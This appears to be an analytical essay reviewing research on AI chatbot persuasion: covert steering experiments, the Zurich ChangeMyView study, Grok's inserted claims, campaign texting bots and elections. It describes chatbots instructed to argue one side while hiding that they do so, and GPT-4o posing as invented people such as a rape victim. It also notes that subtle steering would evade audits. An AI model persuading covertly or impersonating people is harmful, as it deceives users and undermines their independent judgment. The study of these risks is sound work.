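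The covert effect must have been weak partly because the chatbot said so little. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. But people who heard the argument heard it in an average of 2.7 conversations, or roughly 150 words in all, so total length can't be the whole explanation. A few remarks spread over weeks, in conversations about something else, may be easier to ignore or forget than one sustained case. Among people whose conversations in the day before the final survey had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about double the overall estimate. This fits with forgetting, although these people had chosen what to talk about and might have differed from the others anyway.

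Repeating the argument didn't obviously make it more persuasive. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to make its argument. The top third then heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The margin of error on this comparison is larger than the covert effect itself, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

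An earlier test on the same platform is more informative because participants actually discussed the topic. In July 2026, the researchers paid people to talk about social media with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. One argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The first had instructions to stress the benefits, not to volunteer any harms, to steer web searches towards favourable sources, and never to reveal that it was taking a side.

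In that week's survey, the two groups' attitudes were 0.168 standard deviations apart. The gap was 0.101 three weeks later and about 0.03 by the ninth week. The clearest changes were that people who had used the one-sided chatbot agreed less that too much social media harms young people, and less that scientists consider it harmful.

So hidden persuasion could work on these users if the conversation was about the right subject, which makes it hard to blame the tiny effect on basic income on poor persuasion by the models or unusually stubborn participants. But the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because the social-media test compared one-sided answers with balanced ones rather than with no answer, and it covered a topic on which people may have had firmer opinions. The researchers also registered their analysis in advance for the main experiment but not for the social-media test.

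### Steering that people notice

A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users might then notice. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode shows that one change to a chatbot can alter what it says to a great many people at once, but it isn't evidence that anyone was persuaded. The problem was obvious without studying the transcripts, and a case like that is bound to become known. Steering that stayed close to what users had asked about would be much less likely to make the news.

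Even the restrained chatbot in the basic-income experiment made people slightly suspicious. On five-point scales, the covert group rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost, but the evidence for a serious cost is thin, since the covert group trusted the platform as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. A company might well accept such a small loss of goodwill if it badly wanted the result.

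Their other safeguard is that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could send it the same questions at intervals and look for changes. This should quickly catch another case like Grok's. A chatbot that mentions basic income in one conversation out of thirty would be harder to catch, and one that stays on the subject but leaves out half the facts would be harder still.

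### What another chatbot might do

The experiment tested one policy, over eight weeks, with a chatbot that people had known for a month. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a subject where voters already have strong party loyalties. A company could instead tilt answers on many subjects in the same political direction, which would give it far more opportunities to influence users but also give auditors more chances to notice the tilt. It could also train a model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, whereas this experiment only added a paragraph of instructions.

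People were also using the platform as an assistant, partly because they were paid to, so the results may not carry over to companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or affection. A remark about politics might be more persuasive from a character someone has confided in every night for a year than from an assistant answering a question about tax. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with companion chatbots, and it would be hard to justify ethically.

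The participants were unusual too. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. They were more politically engaged than the average voter and more likely to be Democrats. They also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information, which may have made some of them wary.

### Invented people on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided that last problem by not telling people they were in an experiment. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how the researchers had GPT-4o argue through anonymous accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView. The accounts reportedly ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for how often they changed people's minds. In a test by OpenAI, contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments on similar material at about the 78th percentile.

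The ChangeMyView study became public in 2025, and the researchers abandoned it after a backlash. Participants hadn't consented, and the model's comments falsely claimed to come from people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. ChangeMyView users expect others to try to change their minds, so they were deceived about who was speaking rather than about the intent to persuade. Someone who reconsiders an opinion because a rape victim has described her experience is responding to what would be a good reason if she existed, and no amount of careful thought about the comment would show them that she didn't.

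The 98th percentile is also hard to interpret because it doesn't separate the effect of GPT-4o's arguments from the effect of the personal histories it invented. A percentile is a rank, so it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. If most commenters on the forum rarely change anyone's mind, an account could rank very high with a modest success rate. Unlike most voters, people who post there have also asked others to argue with them. The researchers dropped the study, so there is no final published analysis for others to check.

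Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks the lying makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That seems right if the question is how much damage a dishonest operator could do, but it doesn't help much in judging whether chatbots change minds through reasons.

### Getting anyone to talk

A forum like ChangeMyView already has an audience. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is much harder. American campaigns have recently run into this difficulty. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that text voters using chatbots, which record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate, Ace Parsi of West Virginia, called himself "personally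 pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to reach more people.

Most people who get such an invitation ignore it. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, a group supporting the judicial candidate Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters and heard back from just over 10,000, or about 0.9%. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5–2% of the people contacted have a real conversation. Both sets of figures come from organisations with an interest in looking successful.

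Offering money doesn't seem to get many more people to chat with an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (again about 0.9%) wrote at least two.

It isn't clear that people are turning down the AI in particular. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 Americans and Britons to judge descriptions of campaign outreach on issues they cared about. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a human, more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation behind it. But they did not consistently say they would be less willing to take part. Perhaps most people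 don't want to discuss politics with a campaign, whether through a human or a chatbot.

From the advertising test, the researchers also estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per extra vote, compared with about $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a chatbot would be just as effective in the world as in their survey experiment, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. They had asked twelve experts about the advertisements, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median answer, 14%, would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7 a vote, well below the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect and that it would be hard to use on a large scale. Showing their paid advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce an estimated 57,000 votes.

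### The missing evidence from elections

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none, though one might expect some if chatbots can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had been changing minds, the side sending most of them should have beaten its polls.

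Tadepalli finds the same pattern in foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli thinks laboratory studies make persuasion look easy because their participants have agreed to long, detailed conversations with a source they trust by default.

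The midterms are a poor test of chatbots, though. Nearly all that money went on advertisements, which don't hold conversations, and an election result has too many causes to infer the effect of one of them from a polling error. Even very persuasive conversations would probably not show up in the totals. Suppose the Wisconsin texts had shifted support by 21 percentage points among the 10,000 people who replied, the same shift that the overt conversation about basic income produced. That would be 2,100 people, or about 0.2% of everyone who got a text, which is too small a change to detect with polls that can be wrong by four points.

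Covert operations are even harder to judge, because we know only about the ones someone detected. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen a bot account change anyone's mind on social media, but they might not recognize a bot that was good enough to do so. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremists using AI to recruit and of states using it to create false identities, but says these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

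So the absence of visible effects is decent evidence that political chatbots hadn't swung large numbers of voters by late 2026, but much weaker evidence about how a conversation affects someone who has one. Linch rates AI persuasion overall as somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This rating conflates reach with skill, because Linch gives more weight to an impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, and those effects depend on both.

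*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that the reach of AI persuasion will stay limited, with most people still following little political news even as they use AI more. It also predicts that AI will reinforce people's habits more than it changes their opinions. These predictions could fail if people start bringing political questions to chatbots on their own.

### People who ask for advice

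McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were asking AI for information about the midterms, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. People who ask a chatbot for advice are already paying attention to it, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people to get their attention.

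These requests make up a tiny share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75% of them. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Even so, at these rates every 100 million conversations would include about 510,000 about elections or voting and 10,000 with a request for a voting recommendation.

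Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be mostly those who follow it closely, who are usually the hardest to persuade. That may be true of people who want to discuss the news. It seems less likely to be true of people who ask a chatbot which candidate to vote for, since those with settled views would have little reason to ask. An undecided voter faced with fourteen ballot propositions, as Californians were in 2026, might accept the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny.

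Personal advice is probably a bigger opportunity for persuasion than politics. People constantly ask about work, money and relationships, and they often mean to act on the answer. Shen and colleagues' experiment showed that a chatbot with a hidden incentive can shift people's views on such questions in one sitting. No field experiment has yet followed people who come to a chatbot for advice and randomly varied how one-sided the answers are. The social-media test comes closest, because the chatbot didn't have to find a chance to persuade. In that test, a week of one-sided answers had an effect that was still present three weeks later.
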